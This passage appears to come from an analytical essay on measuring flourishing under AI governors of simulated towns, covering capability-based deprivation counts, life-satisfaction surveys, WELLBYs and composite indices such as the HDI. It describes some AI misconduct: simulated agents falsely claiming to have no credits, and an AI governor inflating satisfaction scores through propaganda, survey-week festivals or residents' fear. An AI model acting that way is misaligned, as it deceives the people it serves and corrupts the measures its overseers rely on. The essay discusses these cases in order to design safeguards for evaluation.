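Sen separates the opportunities people have from the process by which things come about. If the governor assigns a resident the job she would have picked, she has the outcome she wanted but didn't choose it, and so lacks what Sen calls process freedom. M0 would be the same whether she chose the job or was assigned it. *Normative Choices in Measurement Design* describes the measure as capturing only a "rather rudimentary kind of freedom" and leaves agency and process to future extensions.

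There is also a practical argument. Sen has long maintained that no functioning democracy with a free press has suffered a major famine, because rulers who face voters and reporters have a strong incentive to prevent one. The claim applies better to sudden disasters than to slow ones, and Sen has stressed that widespread chronic hunger persisted in democratic India.

People who think well-being consists entirely of pleasant experience will answer that the third town is flourishing. They can add that many citizens who have a vote don't use it. But choosing not to vote differs from having no vote, just as fasting differs from having no food. The disagreement is over whether having a say is part of a good life or only a means to one. If it is only a means, a governor that reliably met every need would make it unnecessary. Even then, silencing the residents would remove one of the main ways to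 find out whether the governor was meeting their needs.

On the capability approach, the residents of the third town are doing well in most respects but are not fully flourishing, and a score should reflect that. The simplest remedy is to publish the share of all residents who lack a say, poor or not, next to M0. Another is to raise the weight on having a say to 0.4, so that anyone who lacks it counts as poor. M0 for the third town would then rise from zero to 0.4. But if the other four indicators shared the remaining weight equally, a resident short of both food and shelter would score only 0.3 and no longer count as poor.

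Adding a governance indicator may not be enough. Bhutan's Gross National Happiness Index, which adapts the Alkire-Foster method to well-being, has 33 indicators in nine equally weighted domains, one of which is governance. It classes people as "deeply happy" if they have enough in 77% of the weighted indicators. Someone who fell short on every governance indicator could still reach 89% and be classed as deeply happy.

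### Three objections

Critics of the approach object that nobody can observe a set of options. An evaluator can see that a resident has not eaten, but not whether the resident could have. The usual reply is to measure functionings that almost everyone wants, so that going without one is good evidence that a person could not achieve it. *Normative Choices in Measurement Design* adds that the poverty cutoff, *k*, lets people opt out of some functionings without being counted as poor. With *k* at 0.4, a person who fasts and lacks nothing else does not count as poor.

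But under that reply, a person who starves and lacks nothing else does not count as poor either. The cutoff reduces one kind of error by allowing another, so an evaluator who cares about the difference has to ask people why they are going without. Simulations partly solve this problem because the evaluator knows the rules and can work out what each agent could have done. Even then, the answer can be unclear. The rules allowed the Grok agents that died with unspent credits to recharge, but if they could not plan well enough to do so, they were hardly free to recharge in any real sense.

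Others call lists of capabilities paternalistic because someone else decides what is good for people. Measuring capabilities instead of functionings answers part of this objection, since a person can have the freedom to do something and never use it. But the argument from adapted preferences strengthens the objection, because it permits an evaluator to overrule what people say they want, and a governor could use the same excuse. Sen's standard is what a person would value "on serious and fearless reflection", so the evaluator must create the conditions for such reflection, for instance by letting residents discuss the list in private and with access to the facts. Scoring a governor only on crime isn't neutral either, since it amounts to using a list with one item.

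The third complaint is that the cutoffs are arbitrary. Alkire and Foster admit that any choice of deprivation cutoff is "somewhat arbitrary" and recommend trying nearby values. They advise the same for *k*. The two towns show why:

| Poverty cutoff *k* | Town 1: H | Town 1: M0 | Town 2: H | Town 2: M0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.22 | 1.0 | 0.22 |
| 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.18 | 0.1 | 0.04 |
| 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.14 | 0 | 0 |
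| 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.08 | 0 | 0 |

Town 2 is much worse than the other town by headcount (H) at the lowest cutoff and better at the next three, but it is never worse by M0. Alkire and Foster prove that M0 gives a ranking that holds at every cutoff for more pairs of populations than H does. That ranking does not show the size of the difference, which in this case ranges from zero to 0.14.

Rankings can be more stable in real data. Alkire and Foster applied the method to a 2004 survey of 45,884 American adults, with indicators for income, health, health insurance and schooling. M0 was highest for Hispanic adults, lower for African-American adults and lowest for white adults, whether the poverty cutoff was one, two, three or four deprivations. The choice of indicators mattered more than the cutoff. Hispanic adults made up 37.5% of those below the income poverty line but 46.6% of those with at least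 two deprivations, largely because so many lacked insurance or a high-school diploma.

An evaluator who distrusts *k* altogether can show directly how deprivations overlap. *Multidimensional poverty analysis* (2012) calls the choice between a single index and a dashboard a "false dichotomy" and suggests alternatives such as Venn diagrams showing who suffers which deprivations together. For the two towns, a simple tally is enough. In Town 1, five residents have no deprivations, two have one, one has two, one has three, and one has four. In Town 2, nine residents have one deprivation and one has two.

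### What the evaluator has to record

This requires more detailed records than an order metric does. A crime count needs only a list of events, but the counting method needs data on every indicator for each person over the same period. The data should describe individuals rather than households wherever possible. Household surveys are cheaper, but they usually give every member the same score, so a wife who eats last will look as well fed as her husband.

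The file should also record levels, not just passes and fails, so that the evaluator can try other cutoffs later and measure how far below the cutoff people are. Alkire and Foster's M1 accounts for the size of the shortfall by multiplying M0 by the average shortfall of the poor as a fraction of the cutoff. If the energy cutoff were 20, an agent at 5 would have a shortfall of 0.75 and one at 18 a shortfall of 0.1, but M0 would treat them alike. M1 makes sense only if equal steps on the scale matter equally. That is doubtful for a need like knowledge, and even for energy if an agent at 2 is in far more danger than one at 7.

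If the evaluator can only find out what people have, such as income or rations, the file also needs to include whatever affects their use of it, including illness, disability, pregnancy and the kind of work they do. Measuring nutrition or mobility directly makes most of this extra information unnecessary. For anything that people might reasonably choose to give up, the file needs to include their reasons, as told to someone who does not answer to the governor.

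*Emergence World* already generated much of the data the method requires. An evaluator could set a cutoff for each of the four needs logged for every agent, then calculate M0 for each town on each day. Influence would be a poor indicator of having a say, because an agent could restore it by punching another agent. The voting records would be a better indicator, provided they showed whether each agent could safely propose and oppose measures, and whether any of its proposals passed.

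## Asking people how their lives are going

Counting deprivations requires somebody to decide what goes on the list. The British economist Richard Layard and others who want governments to aim at well-being would rather ask people directly how their lives are going. In answering a single question about their lives as a whole, people can take account of a bad back, a kind neighbour or the loss of a child, even if no evaluator thought of these things, and can give each the weight it has for them.

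### The case for asking

In *A Happy Choice* (2019), the economists Frijters, Clark, Layard and a colleague argue that a government exists for its citizens' well-being and that citizens are the right people to judge how well their lives are going. An official who asks residents how satisfied they are lets them decide what a good life contains, instead of deciding it for them by scoring their housing and schooling.

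In 1932 the economist Lionel Robbins doubted that anyone could measure people's inner lives scientifically, and most economists agreed with him until the 1990s. Frijters and colleagues reply that a measure can be useful long before it is perfect. Their example is the quality-adjusted life year (QALY), which health services use to compare treatments by how much life they add and how healthy that life is. Early versions drew criticism, and health services improved them over decades of use.

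The World Happiness Report takes a similar view and ranks countries every year by how people rate their lives. In its latest ranking, Helliwell, Aknin and colleagues (2026), in *International evidence on happiness and social media*, explain that they don't build an index from income, health and the other things that go with a good life because it would reflect their own choice of what to include. They prefer to "let the judgements of individual respondents rule the rankings".

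### Evaluation, feeling and meaning

The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, publishes guidelines for the national statistics offices that ask these questions. The latest edition, *Measuring subjective well-being* (2025), distinguishes three kinds of report. A life evaluation is a considered judgement of one's life or some part of it. Affect is how a person feels, usually over the past day. Eudaimonia, a term from Greek philosophy, is the sense that one's life is worthwhile and has meaning. A person's answers can differ across the three. For example, the parent of a newborn may have felt exhausted and tearful all of yesterday, yet be satisfied with life and certain that it is worthwhile.

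Surveys commonly ask for a life evaluation in one of two ways. The World Happiness Report uses the Cantril ladder. Respondents imagine a ladder with steps numbered from 0, the worst possible life for them, to 10, the best possible, and say which step they are on. Most official surveys instead ask people how satisfied they are with life as a whole, also from 0 to 10.

The wording of the question matters. Padgett, Felton and colleagues (2026), in *Life Satisfaction is More Strongly Correlated with Flourishing Than Cantril’s Ladder*, compared the two questions in 22 countries. In every country, satisfaction correlated more strongly than the ladder with people's answers about their health, relationships, sense of purpose and other parts of life. Earlier qualitative research had suggested that the ladder question makes people think mainly of money and status. Padgett and colleagues therefore expected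 the ladder to correlate more strongly with answers about money, but in 14 countries satisfaction did. The comparison somewhat favours satisfaction because that question comes from the same 12-question index as the items they tested it against.

### A calculation in WELLBYs

Layard's school adds up life satisfaction in well-being-adjusted life years, or WELLBYs. One WELLBY is a one-point change in one person's life satisfaction for one year. Suppose a governor spends £600,000 on a year of evening buses, and the 2,000 residents who live near the routes end up 0.1 points more satisfied than similar residents elsewhere:

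2,000 people × 0.1 points × 1 year = 200 WELLBYs

£600,000 ÷ 200 = £3,000 per WELLBY

If the same money could treat 300 people for depression and raise each person's life satisfaction by one point for a year, it would buy 300 WELLBYs at £2,000 each. The governor should then fund the treatment instead of the buses, even though the two have no other common unit.

The British government also puts a price on a WELLBY. In its *Wellbeing guidance for appraisal*, the low end of the range matches the value officials already gave a QALY, and the high end comes from studies of what people would pay for more satisfaction. The central figure is £13,000, or £15,920 in 2024 prices according to the CEP, a research centre at the London School of Economics. At £13,000 per WELLBY, the buses would be worth £2.6 million.

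Summing people's scores assumes that every person counts equally and that every point on the scale is equally valuable (What Works Wellbeing, 2020). It therefore counts a rise from 2 to 3 the same as a rise from 8 to 9, and treats one person's 6 as the same as another's.

### How well the answers hold up

Life-satisfaction answers are noisy for any one person. Researchers Alan Krueger and David Schkade asked the same people twice, two weeks apart, and found a correlation of 0.59 between their answers, where 1 would mean perfect agreement. Averaging over thousands of people removes most of this noise.

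The OECD reports that people's answers about how their lives are going predict their later health, their success in education and work, and how they vote. In an annex to the guidelines, the OECD (2025) adds that people with a weaker sense of meaning are more likely to develop a chronic illness within four years. Some of them may already have been unwell when they answered, so a weak sense of meaning may not be the cause.

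National averages also respond to disaster. Afghanistan's ladder score fell by almost 2.7 points between the 2013 and 2026 reports, to 1.45, the lowest of 147 countries. Among Afghan women the score is 1.26. Scores in eight countries have fallen by more than a point since 2006–2010, and most of those countries are in or near war zones.

Helliwell and colleagues find that six factors account for more than three-quarters of the variation in ladder scores across countries and years: income per head, healthy life expectancy, having someone to count on, freedom to choose what to do with one's life, generosity and corruption. The same factors explain only 43% of the variation in positive emotions and 35% in negative ones, so emotions depend more than ladder scores do on things outside the model.

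Four of the six factors come from the same survey as the ladder scores, and cheerful people might give positive answers to every question. To check, the researchers randomly split each country's respondents in half and used one half's answers to explain the other half's ladder scores. The estimated effects shrank by less than 6%. This rules out personal temperament as the main explanation, but not national habits of answering, which both halves share. Latin American countries score about half a point higher than the model predicts, and the test can't show whether that comes from close families or from a custom of sounding positive.

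An evaluator should also ignore small differences in survey scores. The World Happiness Report surveys about 1,000 people per country per year and averages three years of data, yet Jamaica could still rank anywhere from 30th to 73rd. The OECD recommends at least 2,000 respondents, and ideally 5,000 or more.

### The Global Flourishing Study

Tyler VanderWeele, an epidemiologist at Harvard, thinks one question is too few. His definition of flourishing covers every part of a person's life, as well as their surroundings, but he measures it in six domains: happiness, health, meaning, character, relationships and financial security. Financial security is mainly a means to the other five, which are ends in themselves. Each domain has two questions, scored from 0 to 10. For health, people rate their physical and mental health. For character, they say whether they always act to promote good and whether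 they can give up happiness now for more later. For financial security, they say how often they worry about bills and how often they worry about safety, food or housing.

*The Global Flourishing Study* (VanderWeele, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) reports the first results from 202,898 people in 22 countries, whom the polling company Gallup surveyed mostly in 2023. The researchers plan to question the same people every year for five years. People's answers to the 12 flourishing questions are reasonably consistent with one another. Cronbach's alpha, a measure of this consistency, ranges from 0.77 in Kenya to 0.96 in Hong Kong.

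Young adults are doing worse than researchers expected. Older studies found that satisfaction dips in middle age, but across these countries combined, flourishing stays at about 7.0 from ages 18 to 49, then rises to 7.36 among people over 80. One survey can't show whether today's young people will recover as they age. People who attend religious services more than once a week average 7.67, compared with 6.86 for those who never attend, but this difference alone doesn't establish its cause. People in richer countries tend to report less meaning in their lives.

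Indonesia has the highest average, 8.10, and Japan the lowest, 5.89. VanderWeele and colleagues ask readers not to treat the order as a ranking, because people in different countries may understand the questions and the scale differently. A country's standing can also depend heavily on the measure used. Tanzania's ladder score of 3.90 is among the ten lowest and Sweden's is the fifth highest, yet their flourishing averages are about level, at 7.19 and 7.10. An evaluator who chose the measure after seeing the results could present either country as a model for the other.

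The study has had difficulty keeping track of participants. *Cohort update* (Padgett, Cowden and colleagues, 2026) reports that the study has added mainland China and that 62% of participants answered again in the second round. The share ranged from 23.5% in Hong Kong to 90.5% in mainland China, where both rounds took place within one calendar year. People with less education were more likely to drop out. Statistical weights can correct for that, but not for reasons for dropping out that nobody recorded. Under a bad governor, the people who stop answering may be the ones whose lives have gone worst.

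None of the 12 questions is about whether people have a say in how they are governed. VanderWeele and colleagues left the wider community out of the index because cultures agree more about what is good for a person than about what makes a good government. The survey covers political voice separately. An evaluator who uses only the index could give full marks to the town from the last section whose residents are well fed but have no say in how they are governed.

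### What VanderWeele and Teubner ask of AI

VanderWeele and Teubner (2026), in *Flourishing Considerations for AI*, apply the six domains to AI products. They want developers to train chatbots to steer people towards flourishing, send them back to friends, family and counsellors, and remind them regularly that they are talking to a machine. They also want benchmarks for this, and one, the Flourishing AI Benchmark, already exists. Their most controversial proposal is to stop making companion chatbots, which they think may relieve loneliness for a while but weaken people's ability and motivation to form real relationships. They acknowledge that the long-term effects still need study. Both have business interests in the area. VanderWeele reports consulting fees from a technology company, Gloo, and Teubner co-founded another, Filter Labs.

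VanderWeele and Teubner write about developers and users and largely set government aside, but two of their points also apply to AI governors. A governor could give every lonely resident a companion chatbot, see satisfaction rise within a month, and do damage that appears only years later, so an evaluator needs to keep asking residents about their lives long after a policy starts. They also argue that people can't hand over their reasoning to a machine without losing part of what makes a life good. If they are right, a governor that makes every decision well could still leave its residents worse off, and an evaluator who asked only about health or bills would miss it.

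### Do people get used to hardship?

Sen's worry about adapted preferences applies fully to a satisfaction score. People seem to adapt to some things and not to others. In German surveys that follow the same people for many years, satisfaction rises around a wedding and then returns to roughly where it was. It recovers much less after a serious disability or during long unemployment, and people who stay poor do not seem to get used to poverty. Afghanistan's score has barely risen from the lowest the World Happiness Report has ever recorded.

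Adaptation may still hide much hardship. In the Global Flourishing Study, unemployed Americans score 1.5 points lower than employed ones, but in Kenya the gap is only 0.09. Unemployed Kenyans may have adapted to a common misfortune, or the line between employment and unemployment may be blurred because so many people work informally. Satisfaction scores alone can't show which explanation is right, which is a good reason to collect them alongside the deprivation counts rather than replace the counts with them.

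### Do the numbers mean the same thing?

Two people with equally good lives may answer 6 and 8 because one avoids high numbers. The economist Daniel Benjamin and his colleagues tested for this by asking people to rate things that are the same for everyone, such as the situation of a person in a short written description. If one respondent consistently rates them higher than another does, the two are using the scale differently. The researchers found large differences in scale use, which varied with characteristics such as age, and developed ways to adjust for them. The adjustment changed some standard findings but not others.

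Steady differences like these mostly cancel out when an evaluator compares two governors of the same population, because the same cautious people answer both times. The differences matter more when the evaluator compares groups or countries.

The economists Timothy Bond and Kevin Lang raised a deeper objection in 2019. Answers put people in order, but the step from 6 to 7 may not be as big as the step from 2 to 3. Suppose both residents of one village answer 5, while in another village one answers 2 and the other 7. The first village has the higher average, 5 against 4.5. But if the steps near the top are larger, so that answers of 2, 5 and 7 stand for true levels of 2, 5 and 12, the second village's average rises to 7 while the first's stays at 5. Both scales keep the answers in the same order. People who give the same answer may also differ in how well off they are, which makes the problem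 worse. Bond and Lang showed that they could reverse prominent findings from nine areas of happiness research by stretching the scale.

The OECD lists several replies. Caspar Kaiser and Maarten Vendrik argued that most of the reversals would occur only if people used the scale in implausibly uneven ways. Kaiser and Andrew Oswald found that the less satisfied people are with a job, partner or neighbourhood, the more likely they are to leave it. The relationship is close to a straight line, as one would expect if the steps on the scale were roughly equal. Shuo Liu and Nick Netzer used response times. People answer faster when their feelings are far from the boundary between two answers, so timing gives some information about differences in feeling between people who give the same answer.

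These replies make it reasonable to treat the steps as roughly equal, although they don't prove it. The OECD has promoted such questions since 2013 and is hardly neutral, but the evidence from behaviour does not depend on its opinion. As a precaution, an evaluator can publish how many people gave each answer, recalculate the averages with the top and bottom of the scale stretched, and call two governors tied if this changes their order.

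*On dashboards and indicators* (Fleurbaey, 2026) summarises work by Alberto Prati and Claudia Senik, who found that the scale can also shift over time. Looking back, people say their lives have improved, yet the scores they give their current lives stay flat from year to year. One explanation is that they raise their standards as life gets better, so a 7 today describes a better life than a 7 did twenty years ago. When Prati and Senik based their measure of satisfaction on the improvements people reported, American satisfaction rose over time much as national income did.

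People may remember the past as worse than it was, so this doesn't settle the matter. But it means that satisfaction scores could stay flat for a decade while a governor improved people's lives, and that another governor could keep them flat by lowering what people expect. The OECD guidelines include an optional question on how satisfied people were a year ago, which would help distinguish the two cases.

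### When the governor can change the answer

The objections so far concern honest error, but an AI governor that also runs the news feed, the school curriculum or residents' personal assistants can affect what residents say about their lives without improving their lives. It could persuade them that other towns are far worse off, or distract them with a festival or a cash bonus in survey week, which would especially lift answers about yesterday's mood. Residents may also give high scores because they suspect the governor reads their replies. The total could therefore be misleading even if every form is genuine, whereas a dishonest police force has to falsify its records to lower the crime count.

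The 2026 ladder ranking suggests how hard it is to detect guarded answers. The United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia and the United States rank 21st, 22nd and 23rd, with averages within 0.005 of each other. People in the first two can't vote their rulers out. Prosperity may make up for that in their eyes, or some may be careful about what they tell an interviewer. The averages are compatible with either explanation.

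Some ways of changing how people see their lives are legitimate. Frijters and colleagues expect the cheapest gains to come from mental health care and from teaching emotional skills, both of which work partly by changing a person's outlook. Therapy differs from propaganda roughly in that people would still welcome its influence once they knew how it worked. An evaluator can test this by telling a random group of residents exactly what the governor did, including what it left out of the news, and then asking them again. If their satisfaction drops sharply, much of the gain probably came from keeping them uninformed.

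People independent of the governor should draw the survey sample, write the questions and keep the replies. They should interview throughout the year, on dates the governor can't predict. Several of the OECD's ordinary survey rules also serve as safeguards. Interviewers should see people in private and never let one member of a household answer for another. The well-being questions should come near the start, because a question about income or crime just before them can affect the answers. The survey method should stay the same from year to year, since people give higher scores by telephone than in person.

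Removing names does not guarantee anonymity when the governor holds everyone's records. Age, street and occupation may be enough to identify a respondent, so the surveyors should release only totals for large groups. They can also keep the interviewer from knowing who is doing badly. Each respondent secretly tosses a coin, says "yes" on heads, and on tails answers truthfully whether life is going badly. If 60% say yes, about 50 points come from people who tossed heads. The other 10 come from the half who tossed tails, so about 20% of residents are doing badly. If only 8% admit it when asked directly, the other 12% are probably afraid to. The method works only if people believe that nobody else can see the coin.

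Finally, the evaluator should compare the answers with people's behavior and health. Dissatisfied people tend to quit jobs, move away and fall ill. If satisfaction rises under a new governor while departures, suicides and hospital admissions stay where they were, the answers may have changed for some reason other than better lives. This is more likely if satisfaction used to track these figures. The governor must not control those records either.

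### Asking simulated residents

Researchers can put the same questions to the agents in a simulated town, but the replies can't show how humans would fare. A language model playing a resident produces the answer that its training and instructions make likely. It can't feel cold, and it hasn't lived through years of hardship and adapted to them. Its statements about its own condition may also be false, as when agents in the Claude town pleaded that they had no credits while the ledger showed that they did. A simulation is more useful for studying the governor, because the evaluator knows every agent's actual condition. The evaluator can announce a satisfaction survey, tell the governor that its score depends on the result, and see whether the governor responds by repairing houses or by sending out cheerful messages.

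## Combining the dimensions, or keeping them apart

An evaluator now has several figures for each governor, such as deaths, crimes, deprivation counts and satisfaction scores, in different units. The evaluator can show them side by side on a dashboard or combine them into a composite index. Building an index means putting the indicators on a common scale, choosing a formula to average them, and deciding whether any indicator should have a floor, a minimum that a governor has to meet before other gains count. Each choice can change which governor ranks first. M0 already combines deprivations, but it does so for each person, whereas most composite indices combine figures for a whole society.

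### Rescaling with goalposts

The best-known composite index is the Human Development Index (HDI), which the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) has published since 1990. It covers life expectancy, schooling and national income per head. Each indicator has two goalposts, the lowest and highest values on its scale, and a simple formula turns the actual figure into a number between 0 and 1:

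rescaled value = (actual − lowest) ÷ (highest − lowest)

The goalposts for life expectancy are 20 and 85 years. UNDP's *Human Development Report 2025 technical notes* (2025) justify the lower one by noting that no country in the twentieth century had a life expectancy below 20, and describe the upper one as a realistic aspiration. Benin's life expectancy of 60.8 years therefore scores (60.8 − 20) ÷ (85 − 20), or 0.628. The income goalposts are $100 and $75,000, and UNDP takes the logarithm of income first because an extra dollar does more for a poor country than for a rich one. As a result, each doubling of income adds about 0.105 to the income score, whether from $1,000 to $2,000 or from $20,000 to $40,000.

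The upper goalpost also works as a cap. Nine countries had incomes per head above the $75,000 cap in 2023, and further income growth no longer raises their scores. Life expectancy in Hong Kong has already passed the cap of 85 years. A cap can be useful in scoring a governor because it stops a surplus of one thing from making up for a lack of another. But a cap that is too low hides real differences between good governors.

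A goalpost can also be too high. *Emergence World* measures social bonds by dividing the number of one-way relationships its ten agents declared by the 90 possible. A score of 1 would require every agent to declare a relationship with every other, which is an unreasonable standard. Akkil and colleagues consider a society well connected if it scores above 0.40. If 0.40 were the upper goalpost, the Claude town's score for bonds would rise from 0.36 to 0.90.

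For some indicators, more is better only up to a point. Akkil and colleagues consider a town healthy when 55% to 85% of votes are in favour, because a lower share suggests gridlock and a higher one suggests rubber-stamping. The rescaling formula would give full marks for unanimity. To include such an indicator in an index, an evaluator has to give full marks inside the band and fewer outside it.

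### What one dimension can buy in another

Once the indicators share a scale, the evaluator has to choose how to average them. Most of the usual choices are cases of the generalised mean. For *n* rescaled values x₁ to xₙ, it is

M = ((x₁ᵖ + x₂ᵖ + … + xₙᵖ) ÷ n)^(1/p)

The number *p* controls how far a high value can make up for a low one. At *p* = 1 the formula gives the arithmetic mean. As *p* approaches 0 it gives the geometric mean, which is the *n*th root of the product of the *n* values. As *p* falls further, toward negative infinity, the lowest value counts for more and the mean approaches the minimum.

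Suppose a town scores 0.8 on food and 0.4 on having a say. Its governor then restricts protest, which lowers the second score by 0.01. The table shows how much the food score would have to rise to leave the index unchanged.

| *p* | Mean | Town's score | Rise in food that offsets the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Arithmetic | 0.60 | 0.01 |
| 0 | Geometric | 0.57 | about 0.02 |
| −1 | Harmonic | 0.53 | about 0.04 |
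| −∞ | Minimum | 0.40 | no rise is enough |

Under the arithmetic mean, the governor can make up for a loss of people's say with more food, at the same rate however little say they have left. Under the geometric mean, equal percentage changes cancel out, so each further loss of say takes more food to offset than the last. The minimum allows no such trade, but it ignores everything except the weakest dimension, so a governor that doubled this town's food supply would get no credit for it.

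The right choice depends on whether the things being averaged can replace one another. UNDP uses an arithmetic mean within education to combine the schooling adults have had with the schooling children can expect, reasoning that many developing countries have poorly educated adults but are keen to get every child into school. It then uses a geometric mean to combine education with health and income. Urzúa and Vilbert (2024) criticise this mixture in *An Oddity in the Human Development Index*. Benin scores 0.578 on expected schooling but only 0.213 on adults' schooling, and using a geometric mean throughout would lower its HDI from the published 0.515 to 0.495.

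A geometric mean still allows large trade-offs between dimensions. The allocation benchmark that multiplies fairness by efficiency ranks allocators within any one test in the same order as a geometric mean would. A rule that allocated very unequally still beat every language model on that benchmark.

### The Human Development Index changes its mean

Until 2010 the HDI was the arithmetic mean of its three parts. Anand (2018), in *Recasting Human Development Measures*, sets the two formulas side by side:

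old HDI = (health + education + income) ÷ 3

new HDI = (health × education × income)^(1/3)

UNDP made the change so that a country could no longer fully offset a poor result in one dimension with a good one in another. A geometric mean is never higher than the arithmetic mean of the same values, and the gap widens as the values become more uneven. For Benin the gap is small, with a geometric mean of 0.515 and an arithmetic mean of 0.525. NYU DRI's *Human Development Index Debate Round 2* (2010), a blog post from a development institute at New York University, applies both formulas to the 2010 data. The new formula substantially lowered the scores of countries whose scores were already low, most of them in sub-Saharan Africa.

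Any index that combines income with life expectancy implies a rate of exchange between them, and the economist Martin Ravallion objected to the rate implied by the new formula. In *Valuing longevity in the Human Development Index* (2011), he calculated how much extra annual income per person would make up for losing one year of life expectancy. It was 51 cents in Zimbabwe, the poorest country in the data, and about $9,000 in the richest countries. The implied value of a year of life was over 17,000 times higher in the richest country than in the poorest, although income was only 460 times higher. A government in Zimbabwe could have let its hospitals collapse and still raised its HDI with a little economic growth.

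The figure is low because Zimbabwe's income was barely above the lower goalpost. Its income score was therefore close to zero, and a few cents were enough to raise it by a large percentage. In a geometric mean, a percentage rise in one score offsets an equal percentage fall in another, so those few cents made up for the loss of a year of life.

Income looked so weak in Zimbabwe only because of where UNDP had put the goalpost. This undercuts the defence that the geometric mean worked as intended by favouring the country's weakest dimension. Ravallion notes that other goalposts would have made the valuations less sensitive to the new formula. An evaluator needs to choose the goalposts together with the mean rather than leave them as a technical detail to settle later.

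Ravallion's *Troubling tradeoffs in the Human Development Index* (2012) also found that the new HDI valued extra schooling at many times its economic return, and proposed an alternative index. Zambrano's reply, *The 'Troubling Tradeoffs' Paradox and a Resolution*, finds that the alternative has more sensible trade-offs but the HDI produces more sensible rankings. Zambrano traces both faults to specific assumptions behind the formulas and shows how to build an index without them. The practical lesson is to check both the rankings an index produces and what it would let a governor sacrifice.

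### Four towns and three rankings

The table shows how much these choices matter in the simulated towns. It rescales four indicators from *Emergence World* for four of its five towns. Absence of crime is 1 minus the number of crimes divided by 700, a goalpost just above the Gemini town's total of 683. The other three are the share of agents alive at the end, the share of possible relationships that agents declared, and the share of standard tools that at least three agents used. The means weight all four indicators equally and use unrounded figures.

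| | Claude | Gemini | Mixed | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survival | 1 | 1 | 0.30 | 0 |
| Absence of crime | 1 | 0.02 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Social bonds | 0.36 | 0.48 | 0.38 | 0.01 |
| Shared tool use | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.82 | 0.21 |
| **Arithmetic mean** | 0.77 | 0.57 | 0.50 | 0.31 |
| **Geometric mean** | 0.72 | 0.31 | 0.46 | 0 |
| **Minimum** | 0.36 | 0.02 | 0.30 | 0 |

The GPT-5-mini town ranks second on absence of crime alone but last on all three combined scores. Its arithmetic mean is still 0.31, more than half the Gemini town's, and almost all of the 0.31 comes from its low crime. Its geometric mean is zero because a zero on any dimension makes the whole product zero.

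The order of the middle two towns depends on the type of mean. The arithmetic mean ranks the Gemini town, where everyone survived amid constant crime, above the Mixed town, where seven of ten agents died. The geometric mean reverses this order because the Gemini town's score for absence of crime is so close to zero. Under the generalised mean, the order switches when *p* falls below about 0.58. Few people could say whether their view of crime and death corresponds to a *p* of 0.5 or 0.6.

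The reversal also depends on the goalpost. If it is 1,000 crimes instead of 700, the Gemini town's score for absence of crime rises from 0.02 to 0.32, and its geometric mean rises to 0.58, above the Mixed town's 0.50. The order switches at about 795 crimes. The breakdown by agent gives a lower count of 237 crimes for the Mixed town, but using it does not change the order at either 700 or 1,000.

The goalpost of 700 came from the results, which is a common but bad practice. If researchers added a sixth town that recorded 990 crimes and again set the goalpost just above the worst total, at 1,000, the Gemini town would overtake the Mixed town, although nothing in either had changed. Evaluators should set the goalposts before the test, based on what they judge to be intolerable and good enough.

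A geometric mean also becomes very sensitive to small changes near the lower goalpost. With the goalpost at 700, another 17 crimes would have reduced the Gemini town's score to zero, the same as a town whose agents had all died. The GPT-5-mini town declared only one relationship. If one of its agents had survived, declaring a second relationship would have raised the town's score as much as saving a second agent, because each would have doubled one of the four values. Analysts often avoid zeros by adding a small amount to every value. For example, UNDP adds one year of schooling to everyone when it calculates inequality in education. But the size of the addition also affects the ranking.

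These four indicators are weak proxies for flourishing. The bonds that agents could declare include "rival", so a town full of enemies could score well. The counts of bonds and tools cover the whole run, so the Mixed town still gets credit for those from agents that later died. Nothing in the table measures whether agents were close to running out of energy or could safely oppose a proposal. The Claude town comes first under all three formulas, so its rank doesn't depend on which of them is used, but better indicators could still lower it.

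### One number or thirty-one

Governments are having the same argument about how to supplement gross domestic product (GDP), the value of the goods and services an economy produces. In May 2025 the UN Secretary-General appointed a panel of economists and statisticians to propose measures that go beyond it. The panel's report, *Counting What Counts* (High-Level Expert Group on Beyond GDP, 2026), proposes a dashboard of 31 indicators covering peace, human rights and the planet; current well-being; equity and inclusion; and the resources that future well-being will depend on. Countries already collect nearly half of the indicators for the Sustainable Development Goals.

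The experts acknowledge that when one indicator improves and another gets worse, a dashboard can't show whether a country is better off overall. They wanted a headline figure to publish alongside the dashboard but could not agree on one. The report describes two options. The first is household income per head, adjusted up or down according to how equally people share it. The second starts from that figure and reduces it wherever a country falls short of a benchmark in health, air quality or another dimension. The main difficulty with the second is finding weights that reflect what people care about.

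UN member states haven't settled whether to combine the dimensions either. A paper sent to them in September 2026 drew on more than 160 submissions. Some contributors want no headline number, others want a few, and others want a single composite index (United Nations, 2026). Talks resumed on 10 November under Spain and Malaysia to negotiate a General Assembly resolution.

Supporters of a single headline number point out that dashboards have had little influence. Samans, Ben Rouin and colleagues (2026) argue in *Progressing Beyond GDP* that the indicators for the Sustainable Development Goals were too many and too varied to become a practical alternative to GDP. Tsuyuki-Tomlinson, writing for the United Nations University, similarly argues that scattered indicators tend to become secondary priorities. But the Human Development Index has offered a single number since 1990 and has not displaced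 GDP, so simplicity alone isn't enough.

A long dashboard also makes it easy to choose a flattering result. In *Emergence World*, each of the four towns in the table came first or tied for first on at least one indicator. Even the GPT-5-mini town did, because the researchers verified no deceptions there. The developers of Claude, Gemini and GPT-5-mini could each truthfully advertise that their model came first or tied for first on some measure.

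Fleurbaey argues, more fundamentally, that nobody who decides consistently can avoid an index. If a person's choices between societies never contradict one another, they amount to a ranking, which a numerical formula can represent. An evaluator who looks at the dashboard and prefers the Gemini town to the Mixed town has still judged that saving seven agents matters more than preventing 331 crimes, though without a written formula that judgment is hidden.

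Strict priority is a technical exception to this argument. If no gain in anything else could outweigh the smallest loss of life, and both vary continuously, no single number can represent the ranking. Measurements are never that fine, so this hardly matters in practice. A more important limit is that people may have no settled ranking. They may be certain that the Claude town did better than the GPT-5-mini town but have no view about the other two. A dashboard lets them leave the ranking incomplete. Without weights, one town clearly beats another only if it is at least as good on every indicator and better on at least one. Of the six pairs in the table, this is true only of the Claude and GPT-5-mini towns. Anyone who needs to rank the towns in another pair has to weigh some indicators against others.

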